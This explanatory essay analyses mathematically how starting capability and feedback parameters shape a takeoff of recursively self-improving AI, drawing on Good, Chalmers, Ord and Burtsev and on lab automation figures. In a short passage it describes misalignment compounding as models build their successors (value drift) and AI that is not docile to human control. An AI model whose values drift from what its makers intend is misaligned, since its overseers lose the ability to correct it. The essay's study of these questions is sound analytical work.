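# How starting conditions shape the takeoff of self-improving AI

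## Self-improving AI, takeoff and what counts as a starting condition

Recursive self-improvement is when artificial intelligence (AI) systems help to build more capable AI systems, which then help more with the systems after them. Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Researchers disagree about whether takeoff will happen, how long it would last, and how much its course would depend on its starting conditions: the first systems' capabilities, the computing power and number of researchers available to develop them, the data used to build them, and their goals. The idea is about sixty years old, and for most of that time mainly a small circle of mathematicians, philosophers and futurists discussed it. By 2026 the leading AI companies were publishing figures on how much of their research their AI systems carry out.

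### Good's argument and the step it assumes

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine would be a better designer than any person. If people built it, it could therefore design a machine better than itself, and each successor could do the same. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow, and he thought the first such machine would more likely than not be built before the end of the twentieth century.

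Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. If each machine can design a better one, the machines keep getting better, but that doesn't establish by how much. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) examined the argument premise by premise to find what is missing. Call the human designers AI₀ and the first system more intelligent than they are AI₁, and let δ be the ratio between the two intelligences. The argument works only if AI₁ can build an AI₂ that exceeds it by at least the same ratio δ, and so on for each later system. That requires what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate (or larger) increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Good assumed this without arguing for it.

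Chalmers lists three ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence might have an upper limit, it might be only loosely correlated with design skill, or returns might diminish, so that a 10% gain in one generation yields 5% in the next, 2.5% in the one after, and so on. In that last case, every machine still designs a better one, as Good required, but intelligence never rises more than about 21% above its starting point. If the gain instead stayed at 10%, intelligence would grow a hundredfold in 49 generations.

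The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* gives some evidence against the proportionality thesis. The number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, while performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction improved roughly linearly as hardware grew exponentially. This is a real problem for anyone who expects intelligence to rise in proportion to its inputs. It is weaker evidence against the proportionality thesis, which is about what a better designer achieves, not what more transistors achieve. Whether improvement looks linear also depends on the scale, and a chess rating is a logarithmic measure of the odds of winning. Chalmers points out that the thesis only needs to hold for one type of system, over perhaps a hundred generations. He adds that the process could start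 below human level if some weaker system can already improve on itself.

### Rival definitions

Good had no name for the loop. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky popularised "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s and may have coined it, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). People now use the term for at least three different things, which two of the same researchers distinguish in a note for METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Some people, including Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk, use it for any feedback from AI capability to AI improvement. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), published by Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark apply it only to a system that designs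 and develops its own successor without people. Clark has also used the term more loosely. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, quotes him distinguishing this "maximalist" version from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of AI laboratories compounds.

The developments these three definitions describe don't have to happen in that order. AI systems could take over all of the research and progress could still slow, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Progress could also accelerate sharply while people still do part of the work. Recursive self-improvement has the wide sense here, close to the one in Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), which includes cases where humans do almost everything and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. Cunningham and colleagues avoid the term in their technical work and ask instead about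 self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that speeds up with no growth in outside inputs such as human labour.

Takeoff also has competing definitions. The best-known test comes from Paul Christiano's *Takeoff Speeds* (2018), which Cunningham quotes. Takeoff is slow if the world economy completes a doubling over four years before it first doubles within a single year, and fast otherwise. Robin Hanson put the world economy's doubling time at about fifteen years in 2008, so even a slow takeoff would mean far faster growth than that. Christiano's test measures world output, though, and research ability inside a laboratory could advance well before output does. Cunningham and colleagues separate "narrow" capabilities, which are useful for improving AI, from the "broad" ones that most of the economy needs.

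### Measuring capability

All of this requires a way to measure how capable a system is. Chalmers noticed that if an explosion occurs on one measure of intelligence, there is almost certainly a rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one, on which it doesn't, so the conclusion can depend on the choice of scale. The recent literature mostly uses two measures, and both have known flaws.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score, which allows comparison between models that were never tested on the same benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero, so "twice the ECI" has no clear meaning, and researchers ask what a one-point increase brings.

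METR's time horizon uses a more tangible unit, the time a skilled person would need for a task. It is the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic cites about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024 and about twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two years later. For the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, METR could only estimate "at least" 16 hours, because METR's test tasks were not much longer than that. A model with a twelve-hour horizon at 50% fails half of the tasks of that length, so the figure does not mean that it can be left unsupervised for twelve hours.

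Capability differs from algorithmic efficiency, which is the inverse of the training compute (the computation spent on training) needed to reach a given level of capability. If a new method reaches the same level with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Cunningham and colleagues use a simple measure of efficiency based on the training compute needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, at predicting text. Better algorithms cut that requirement by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 per year. They caution that a fuller account would also have to cover practical abilities and allow for gains that appear only at large scale.

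Economists use elasticities to link such quantities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input changes by 1% and the others stay fixed. If the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5, then 1% more researchers bring about 0.5% more discoveries, and a laboratory must quadruple its staff to double its output. Good's missing step, the proportionality thesis, is that the elasticity of design ability with respect to intelligence is at least 1. In the example where 10% yields 5% and then 2.5%, it is about 0.5.

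### Starting conditions and parameters

A starting condition is the level, when a process begins, of a quantity that then changes. A parameter is a fixed number that governs how that quantity changes. In a bank account, the balance on the first day is a starting condition and the interest rate is a parameter. At 5% interest, a £2,000 deposit grows to about £22,900 after fifty years, and a £1,000 deposit grows to half that. If the £1,000 earned 7% instead, it would overtake the £2,000 deposit earning 5% in the thirty-seventh year. Doubling the deposit and raising the rate both make the saver richer, but in different ways, and a forecaster who confuses them will misjudge how much the starting condition matters.

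Ord begins from the standard equation for self-improving AI, which has the same structure:

dA/dt = kAʳ

Here A is capability, dA/dt is the rate at which it grows, and the starting condition is the initial capability, A₀. The parameters are k and r, where r is the feedback exponent. When r is 1, capability grows like the balance of an ordinary account with compound interest, and when r is above 1, the interest rate rises with the balance.

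Whether something counts as a starting condition or a parameter can depend on the model, and compute is the important example. In one model that Ord discusses, the amount of AI labour equals the stock of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the AI. If the stock stays constant, compute becomes part of k. In the fuller models of Cunningham and colleagues, economic output pays for more chips, so compute changes over time and has its own starting level. These models also allow elasticities to change as AI improves, for instance because a scarce input begins to hold research back. A system that starts out more capable may then face different elasticities from the beginning, so starting conditions and parameters are no longer separate as they are in the bank account example.

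### Four questions inside one word

The question of whether takeoff is "sensitive" to its starting conditions combines several questions, and the bank account helps separate them.

The starting point can affect when takeoff comes, just as the size of a deposit affects when it reaches a given sum. At 5% interest, the £1,000 deposit reaches the same sum about fourteen years after the £2,000 deposit does.

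A different starting point doesn't change the shape of growth for the two accounts, since both follow the same curve, one later than the other. For AI, shape means whether capabilities explode, speed up by some multiple or level off. The choice of takeoff model matters more for this question, because a starting condition that only delays progress in one model could leave progress stalled by a shortage of data or chips in another.

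One AI system's lead over another can be measured as a ratio or as an absolute gap. If two accounts start with £1,000 and £2,000 and both earn 5% a year, the larger balance is always twice the smaller, but the gap between them grows from £1,000 to about £11,500 over fifty years. Which measure matters depends on what advantage the lead gives. Ord worries that faster progress would widen the capability gap between a leading AI system and a rival only a few months behind, making a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

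The final systems also hold values, which have no counterpart in a bank balance. Good recognised this issue when he called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Anthropic raises the possibility that the rare misalignment in today's models (behaviour at odds with what their makers intend) could compound as models build their successors. Cumulative change of this kind over successive versions is called value drift.

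An answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. In a forecast where halving the initial compute delays takeoff by only a year, timing is not very sensitive to compute, but that year could easily determine which company or country gets there first. The forecast also has no bearing on what the systems would aim at.

### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Judging by the companies' own figures, AI systems now do much of the hands-on work of AI research, while people still choose nearly all of its direction. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

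The evidence on judgement is thinner. Anthropic asked models to suggest a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong move, the models' suggestions beat that move only about 20% of the time.

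In September Anthropic added an R&D Automation Index, which grades its research work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* (2026) reports that Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means Claude completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. More than 90% of the work is at least collaborative, and none of it is fully autonomous.

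OpenAI's account is broadly similar. In *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, the company claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, though this measures how long agents run rather than how much they produce. Over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and people still set the research priorities.

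These are the companies' reports about themselves, and outsiders can check little of them. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases of information". There is also no standard method of measurement. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026) reports that Anthropic is itself concerned about using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work. The figures also mostly count activity (code, hours, share of tasks), which could rise a great deal without AI improving any faster.

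That is a reason to distrust the larger multiples, but the absence of full autonomy isn't very reassuring. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, a response to Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, objects that Anthropic's argument overlooks the possibility that AI could substantially accelerate R&D before fully automating it. If METR is right, takeoff could begin while people are still choosing the experiments.

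## When a small difference in starting capability grows, holds or fades

Suppose two AI systems improve according to the simplest model of takeoff, dA/dt = kAʳ, and one starts out 1% more capable than the other. Depending on the feedback exponent r, that 1% lead can fade almost to nothing, stay at 1% permanently, or grow until the leader is a hundred times as capable as the follower.

The follower here starts at a capability of 1 and the leader at 1.01. They have the same r, and k is 1 with time in years, so both begin by improving at about 100% a year. These numbers are illustrative and aren't estimates for any real system.

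### Solving the equation

When r is exactly 1, growth is exponential:

A(t) = A₀eᵏᵗ

For any other r, it helps to look at the quantity A¹⁻ʳ, which changes at a constant rate of (1 − r)k. (Dividing both sides of the equation by Aʳ and integrating gives this.) Capability is then

A(t) = (A₀¹⁻ʳ + (1 − r)kt)^(1/(1−r))

If r is 0.5, A¹⁻ʳ is the square root of capability. The square root rises in a straight line, so capability grows roughly like the square of time. It has no upper limit, but any exponential would eventually overtake it. If r is 2, A¹⁻ʳ is 1/A, and this falls in a straight line until it hits zero, at which point A is infinite. The same thing happens for every r above 1, at the time

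t* = A₀¹⁻ʳ / ((r − 1)k)

Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity, or blow-up. In *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) derive the same expression as the latest possible date for blow-up when capability grows at least as fast as kAʳ with r above 1. If r is 1 or less and k stays bounded, blow-up never happens.

Ord isn't sure that anyone working in the field expects capability to become infinite. The blow-up date makes more sense as a deadline by which something the equation leaves out must have started to limit growth. Before then, the equation could still accurately describe a large rise in capability.

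### What happens to the 1%

| r | Time | Follower | Leader | Ratio | Gap | Lead in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 years | 36.00 | 36.06 | 1.0017 | 0.06 | 3.6 days |
| 1 | 10 years | 22,026 | 22,247 | 1.01 | 220 | 3.6 days |
| 2 | 0.98 years | 50 | 99 | 1.98 | 49 | 3.6 days |

With r at 0.5, the leader's advantage falls from 1% to about 0.17% in ten years. With r at 1, it stays at 1% however capable the two systems become. With r at 2, the leader is almost twice as capable as the follower after 0.98 years and 101 times as capable after 0.99 years, when the follower has reached 100 and the leader 10,100.

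The last column shows how long after the leader the follower reaches the same level. This lag is about 3.6 days in every row. That is how long the follower needs to get from 1 to 1.01 at the start in all three cases, and the lag doesn't change afterwards.

A formula that Ord uses for another purpose shows why. Write the growth equation as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function of capability. Gaining a small amount of capability dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the time needed to get from A₀ to some higher level A′ is

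t(A′) = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to A′

For the follower, this sum has one extra piece at the beginning, the stretch from 1 to 1.01, and is otherwise identical to the leader's. Once the follower reaches 1.01, where the leader began, it follows the same curve as the leader, 3.6 days later.

This also explains the ratios, because while the difference is small, the leader's percentage advantage is roughly its lead in time multiplied by the current growth rate. When r is 0.5, growth slows from 100% a year to about 17% a year by year ten, so a 3.6-day lead gives an advantage of about 0.17%. When r is 2, growth has reached 5,000% a year by the time the follower gets to 50, so the same lead gives a much larger advantage.

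As with the two bank accounts, the starting condition affects when the system reaches a given level, but not the shape of its growth curve. With r at 2, a system that starts from 0.5 instead of 1 takes a year to reach 1 and then blows up a year later, just as the original follower did. Lowering r to 0.5 does change the shape, so that the system never blows up, wherever it starts.

The lead stays constant only if k stays fixed. If more chips became available to both systems and raised k tenfold, both would move through the same levels ten times as fast, and the 3.6-day lead would shrink to about nine hours. The leader would be just as far ahead in capability at that moment, but anyone hoping to use the interval to prepare would have lost most of it. The constant lead also depends on the two systems developing independently, and the systems of rival laboratories don't.

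### Whether the gap grows depends on the scale

In the middle columns of the table, whether the leader is pulling away depends on how the lead is measured. When r is 0.5, the ratio shrinks, but the absolute gap grows sixfold, from 0.01 to 0.06.

Even when r = 2, where both the ratio and the gap increase enormously, whether the difference grows depends on how capability is measured. If capability means the average number of hours a system works between failures, one of the measures Ord considers, then after 0.98 years the follower manages 50 hours and the leader 99. An engineer could equally well describe the same systems by their failures per hour, which is 1/A. The follower's failure rate falls from 1 to 0.02 and the leader's from about 0.99 to 0.01, but the difference between the two rates stays at 0.0099.

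Only the way of assigning numbers to the systems has changed. For any one-variable equation of this kind, as long as capability keeps rising, there is a scale on which progress is a straight line and the gap stays constant. For r = 0.5 that scale is the square root of capability, for r = 1 the logarithm, and for r = 2 the failure rate (with the sign reversed, so that higher is better). The claim that the gap grows is therefore incomplete without a scale. The lead in time doesn't depend on the scale, because relabelling the levels doesn't change when a system passes them.

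Some scales are still more useful than others, depending on what people want the lead for. If a customer wants a 60-hour job done without a mistake, and failures occur at a constant average rate, the system with an average of 50 hours between failures succeeds about 30% of the time and the one with 99 hours about 55%. Neither had a realistic chance at the start, so for this customer the gap has grown a lot. For a customer who has someone check the work every hour, both systems are already about 98% reliable or better, and the difference hardly matters.

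Jafari and colleagues fix a scale by convention, using the logarithm of a model's error on a set of benchmark tasks. They claim that any order-preserving rescaling of the errors on individual tasks leaves their estimate of the growth exponent unchanged, but that can't be right in general. With a single benchmark, such a rescaling could replace capability with its square, and if capability grows with an exponent of 2, its square grows with an exponent of 1.5.

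Their conclusion about whether blow-up occurs is safer. Ord shows that if a measure reaches infinity by some date, so does its logarithm, and so does any other measure that is unbounded whenever the first one is. Chalmers's point about rescaling still applies to growth that is faster than exponential but doesn't reach infinity by a finite date, because the logarithm of such a measure may not grow faster than exponentially.

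Some measures can reach infinity, a mathematical singularity, without an intelligence explosion. For example, if the time between failures becomes infinite, the failure rate is zero and the system is 100% reliable at that kind of task. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the sort of computer work in METR's tests, however long the task, but the system might still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

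### Sensitivity is not chaos

The r = 2 case isn't chaotic, even though a tiny initial difference can become huge. An error of 1% in the starting capability causes an error of about 1% in the blow-up date, and measuring ten times as precisely makes the predicted date ten times as precise. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors in measuring today's state grow until the forecast is worthless (the butterfly effect), while the weather stays within a limited range and keeps returning close to earlier conditions. Measuring today's weather ten times as precisely extends the forecast by only a fixed amount of time.

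A system can amplify small differences without being chaotic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Henri Poincaré's example of a perfectly symmetrical cone balanced on its tip. The slightest push would decide which way the cone falls, but its fall isn't chaotic.

If capability A follows an equation of the form dA/dt = f(A), it can't behave chaotically. Its current level determines its rate of change, so it can't rise from a given level at one time and fall from it at another. It can only rise forever, fall forever or settle at some level. If two systems follow the same equation, the one that starts behind can't overtake the other. In continuous time, chaos needs at least three interacting variables. If change comes in discrete steps, one variable is enough, but it has to fall sometimes, so a model in which every generation of AI is at least as capable as the last can't be chaotic.

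In a model with two variables, the starting point can affect more than the date of the singularity. In *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, Ide and Sornette combined runaway growth with a force that pulls the system back towards equilibrium. In their stock-market version, some investors chase rising prices, while others sell when a share looks too expensive. This produces faster and faster swings that end in a singularity. In one example, steepening the initial slope from −0.3 to −0.7 reduced the swings to a single dip. Their model wasn't about AI, and they stress that its resemblance to a known type of chaos is superficial. But it shows that a result from one-variable models, that the starting point changes only the date, need not hold when there are more variables, and a laboratory has to keep track of compute, data and money as well as capability.

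No published model of takeoff seems to be chaotic, although it is hard to be sure of this. Burtsev's model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) comes closer than most, because it includes a delay between an improvement in AI and its effect on later research, and equations with delays can be chaotic. In his model, small disturbances grow or die away depending on whether the feedback is above a threshold. But every term on the right-hand side of his main equation is positive, so capability only rises, which rules out chaos. Jafari and colleagues use five variables, which is enough for chaos, but they assume that these mostly reinforce one another, and systems like that tend to grow without limit or settle down. AI Impacts discusses chaos in relation to what an AI could predict about the world, not the course of takeoff.

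### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In dAʳ-type models, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity. Ord's paper of August 2026 asks whether this is a real feature of self-improvement or a side effect of raising capability to a fixed power, which economists do largely because it is convenient. He goes back to the general equation dA/dt = f(A) and asks how long the climb to infinity would take:

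t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞

If this total is finite, there is a singularity. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. Growth must also be positive at every level from A₀ upwards, or the system would never get through the lower levels. When the growth rate is a power of A, the total is finite exactly when r is above 1, which is also when growth is faster than exponential, so people who use only powers can easily confuse faster-than-exponential growth with a singularity.

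They come apart for the equation dA/dt = A log(A). The growth rate is log(A), which keeps rising, so growth is faster than any exponential. But the logarithm rises so slowly that the total time comes out infinite, and capability never blows up. It grows doubly exponentially:

A(t) = A₀^(eᵗ)

A system that starts at 2 reaches about 1.1 million after three years, and after five years its capability is a 45-digit number. Even so, its capability remains finite at every date. A rival that starts 1% higher, at 2.02, is 22% ahead after three years and more than four times as capable after five, while its lead in time stays at about five days. A widening ratio between two systems is therefore not evidence that a singularity is coming.

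Ord suggests one way self-improvement could follow such an equation. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each contributes in proportion to log(A) because they learn a little from each other. Total progress is then proportional to A log(A). Ord admits that this holds only under narrow conditions, and that growth could easily fail to follow the equation if ideas get harder to find or researchers duplicate one another's work.

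### Generation time

The equation dA/dt = f(A) also assumes that every improvement contributes to further improvement instantly. In reality, someone or something has to design a new model, train it, test it and put it to work. Ord calls the time for one pass around this loop the generation time.

Suppose that the generation time is fixed. Capability then moves in steps, and each new level is the old one plus f of the old one:

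Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

With f(A) = A², the same function that led to blow-up within a year, capability starting from 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. That is extremely fast, but no choice of f could produce a singularity here, because only finitely many steps fit before any given date and each step adds a finite amount.

This greatly changes the effect of a head start. A rival that starts at 1.01 goes to 2.03, 6.15, 43.99, 1,979 and about 3.92 million. After five generations it is 20% ahead, and both systems are over three million times as capable as when they started. In the continuous version, the leader's capability would have become infinite before the follower got that far. Much of the enormous advantage in the r = 2 case comes from assuming that feedback takes no time.

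When capability grows in steps, the benefit of a small lead also varies more from one ability to another. Suppose an important ability requires a capability of 43. The leader has it after the third step, but the follower, at 42, has to wait for the fourth. If a generation takes six months, a 1% head start has become a six-month lead. If the ability requires only 40, both have it after the third step, and the head start gives no advantage. The smooth equation doesn't show this variation, because in it a 1% difference always amounts to the same few days.

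Generation time doesn't have to be fixed, however. Better AI could shorten the loop, and Ord's main theorem covers this case. Let Tₙ be the length of the nth loop. Capability has a singularity if and only if

- the loop times T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, which he calls the Zeno condition, and
- capability eventually passes every finite level as the loops continue, which he calls the boundlessness condition.

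If the loop times add up to infinity, only finitely many loops finish before any given date, so capability can't have become infinite by then. If capability is bounded, even infinitely many loops won't take it past the bound. But if the loop times have a finite sum and capability has no bound, infinitely many loops finish before some date, and they take capability past every level.

Ray Solomonoff's 1985 toy model meets both conditions. In it, AI researchers take two years to double the speed of computers. Because they run on those computers, they then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The doubling times keep halving and add up to four years, at which point speed in the model becomes infinite.

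A slight difference in how quickly self-improvement loops shorten can matter more to whether a singularity occurs than an astronomical difference in how much each loop improves capability. Ord compares two cases. In the first, the nth loop takes 1/n of a year and multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current level. In the second, the nth loop takes 1/n^1.01 of a year and adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second reaches a singularity, because its loop times add up to a finite total, while 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit.

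The theorem is mathematically correct, but whether it applies to actual AI depends on whether loops can keep getting shorter without limit, and they almost certainly can't. Designing a successor to today's chip-making machines takes decades, and improving a model's main training process takes months. Rewriting the software around a fixed model may take seconds, but this is a small part of what makes AI better, and Ord expects its gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves. Burtsev finds a similar limit. In his model, doing more research per year makes small gains compound faster, but only up to a ceiling that depends on the length of the development cycle.

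Ord therefore thinks takeoff would probably pass through phases. Growth begins at the rate that human researchers can sustain. As AI takes over more of the work, the loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the loop can't get any shorter, growth settles at a much faster exponential rate, then levels off as capability nears some limit. If two systems went through these phases on the same curve, the 1% difference between them would grow, hold and fade in turn. If the growth rate climbed from 100% to 1,000% a year, for example, a lead of 3.6 days would go from a 1% difference in capability to about 10%, stay there through the fast exponential phase, and shrink once growth slowed.

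Even so, self-improvement could be fast. Ord notes that if AI only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

### When the start decides the outcome

According to Ord, these results generally don't depend much on the exact growth function, f. Small additions, multiplications or random wobbles in f usually leave the type of growth unchanged. For example, if f(A) = A² and blow-up comes after one year, subtracting 0.01 from f at every level delays the blow-up by about a day.

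The exception is a change that makes f zero or negative somewhere along the path. Suppose the two systems from the beginning of this section follow dA/dt = A log(A). The logarithm of 1 is 0, so the follower stays at 1 forever. The leader starts slowly, because the logarithm of 1.01 is only about 0.01, but after eight years its capability is over seven trillion. Its lead can't be measured in time, because the follower never reaches 1.01. The example is artificial, since it depends on which level one decides to call 1, but real systems could also have a level at which progress stops. A small difference in starting capability can then determine whether a system keeps improving.

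A ceiling above both systems has the opposite effect. Suppose growth starts exponential but slows to nothing as capability approaches 100. The gap between the systems rises from 0.01 to about 0.25 when they are halfway to the ceiling, then falls below 0.005 by year ten, when both are above 99.5. The leader still passes each level about 3.7 days before the follower, but the difference in their capability is now too small to notice.

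That assumes both systems face the same ceiling. Ord lists several things that could set it, including the laws of physics, the type of hardware, the type of algorithm and a shortage of training data. He adds that an explosion might stall earlier because of limitations in the AI it started from, and he leaves open whether all intelligence explosions would end at the same level. If they would end at different levels, this could be the most important way starting conditions matter. The single-variable equation can't represent this, because it treats the starting system as just a number, and a lower number only means reaching the same ceiling later.

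Small differences in the parameters also matter near the borderlines between types of growth. Consider three systems that all start at 1, with r at 0.99, 1 and 1.01. After one year their capabilities are 2.70, 2.72 and 2.73. After ten years they are still broadly similar, at about 13,800, 22,000 and 37,600. The system with r at 1.01 blows up in year 100, and the other two never do. A forecaster with only the first year's results would have to measure capability with an error of less than 1% to tell the three systems apart.

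Ord concludes that, without strong assumptions about the form of f, no measurement over a limited range can show whether a singularity is coming, because faster growth at a higher level that nobody has observed yet can make up for slow growth at a lower one. Monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would look like the start of a blow-up to someone who had only worked with powers of A, but if the pattern continued, there would be no singularity. He still counts accelerating returns as some evidence for an explosion, and suggests that companies report their generation times, which they can at least measure.

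## The threshold at which improvement begins to feed itself

In the A log(A) example, the system that started 1% behind stayed where it was. If the growth equation contains a loss as well as a gain, a system that starts slightly too low can lose even the capability it has:

dA/dt = A² − A

The A² term is the feedback from capability to progress. The −A term is a loss proportional to capability, as if systems went out of date unless replaced. The feedback is larger than the loss when capability is above 1, and smaller when it is below 1. A system that starts at 1.01 reaches infinite capability after about 4.6 years. One that starts at 0.99 has lost half its capability by then, and has almost none left by year ten.

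If AI research worked like this, few things would matter more than being on the right side of the line on the first day. But the equation leaves out everyone except the AI. Suppose human researchers also contribute a constant amount of progress, c:

dA/dt = A² − A + c

The loss exceeds the feedback by at most 0.25, so if c is above 0.25, capability rises from every level and there is no threshold. With c at 0.3, both systems reach infinite capability in the model in under two years, only 24 days apart. The loss term is also doubtful, because a laboratory can keep its old models and algorithms indefinitely.

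A threshold can also be a parameter value. In dA/dt = kAʳ, for example, the threshold is r = 1 whatever the starting value of A. Most recent models of AI research use this kind of threshold, set by the strength of the feedback between AI and AI research.

### Effort and recalcitrance

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom described the loop as a contest between effort and difficulty. As Benthall restates it in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015), the equation is

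dI/dt = O/R

Here I is a system's intelligence, O is optimisation power (the effort that goes into improving the system) and R is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to improvement). If the system supplies effort in proportion to its intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Benthall replies that recalcitrance could rise with intelligence, for instance because the easiest improvements come first. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, as effort does, the two increases cancel out and intelligence grows by roughly the same amount each year.

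Bostrom's and Benthall's versions are both special cases of a model in which effort is proportional to intelligence, I, and recalcitrance is proportional to I raised to some power p. The feedback exponent r is then 1 − p. Bostrom's constant recalcitrance gives an r of 1, the borderline, and Benthall's version gives 0. For r to exceed 1, effort would have to rise more than in proportion to intelligence, or recalcitrance would have to fall as intelligence rises.

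Benthall expects high recalcitrance because he sees intelligence as dependent on prediction, which a system can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, calculate faster, start from better assumptions or get better data. Accuracy can't exceed perfection, and hardware limits speed. In his analysis, a system can't improve its starting assumptions by itself and has to get data from the outside world. Even if all of this is true, these limits could be far above today's systems, and their existence doesn't determine how hard the next improvement is. Algorithmic efficiency has risen 700-fold since 2019 without reaching such a limit. Benthall doesn't consider his argument decisive.

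### Burtsev's reproduction number

Burtsev expresses the same contest as a single number. He measures capability, x, on a logarithmic scale, so that equal steps in x are equal percentage cuts in the cost of doing a fixed set of tasks. His model then has four main ingredients:

- The recursive gain, a, is how much a small step in capability would raise research productivity if nothing got in the way.
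- The operational closure, χ, is the share of that gain that survives the development pipeline. AI-written code that fails review doesn't survive, and neither does an idea that nobody has the computing power to test.
- The hardening, σ, is how much the same step lowers the productivity of further research, because there is less left to find.
- The delay, τ, is the generation time of the loop.

The recursive reproduction number is χa/σ. Suppose that a step in capability would make research 3% more productive, that half of this gain survives the pipeline, and that the step also makes further progress 2% harder. The reproduction number is then 1.5% divided by 2%, or 0.75. Because this is below 1, small gains shrink from one cycle to the next, whereas they would grow if it were above 1.

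If a, χ and σ are constant and the delay is zero, Burtsev's equation becomes dA/dt = kAʳ, where A = eˣ and r = 1 + χa − σ. The reproduction number passes 1 exactly when the feedback exponent r does, so both mark the same threshold.

The ratio doesn't include the speed of progress or the delay. In this model, doubling the number of researchers or chips would speed up progress but wouldn't by itself move the system past the threshold. How fast AI progresses is therefore not evidence of whether its improvement has begun to feed itself.

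In Burtsev's scenarios the ratio changes as AI improves. He puts today's capability at x = 0 and the limit of current methods at x = 1. Closure rises from 0.5 towards 1 as AI takes on more of the pipeline, and hardening rises from 2 towards infinity as the limit approaches:

reproduction number = aχ(1 − x)/2, with χ = 1/(1 + e⁻¹⁰ˣ)

With a gain of 3, the reproduction number starts at 0.75 and passes 1 at about x = 0.11. It peaks at 1.06 near x = 0.2, because closure has risen faster than hardening. It falls back to 1 by x = 0.3, well before x = 0.5, where Burtsev places artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across a specified set of important tasks. He places superintelligence at x = 0.8.

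He then changes only the gain. All five scenarios start from the same capability and have the same hardening, closure curve and half-year delay.

| Recursive gain | Reproduction number at start | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 24.0 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 21.4 | 53 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.06 | 12.9 | 12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
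| 15 | 3.75 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

The gain affects how quickly superintelligence follows AGI far more than it affects when AGI arrives. The time to AGI falls by a factor of about five from the first row to the last, while the time from AGI to superintelligence falls by a factor of 160. Two forecasters whose AGI dates differ by only a few years could therefore expect very different takeoffs.

Starting capability matters much less. A system that began at x = 0.01 instead of 0 would reach every later level about three months sooner in each scenario, and the interval between AGI and superintelligence would hardly change. Human-led progress continues in every scenario, so a system that starts below the threshold can still cross it.

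Crossing the threshold is also less dramatic than it sounds. Even a gain of 0.5, which never brings the reproduction number near 1, makes superintelligence arrive 22 years earlier. With a gain of 3, the system is above the threshold between x = 0.11 and x = 0.3, but progress speeds up by only about 2% over that stretch, ignoring the delay. Without feedback, it would have slowed by more than a third. Someone watching the pace of progress would see it hold almost steady, and couldn't tell from this that feedback now outweighed the growing difficulty.

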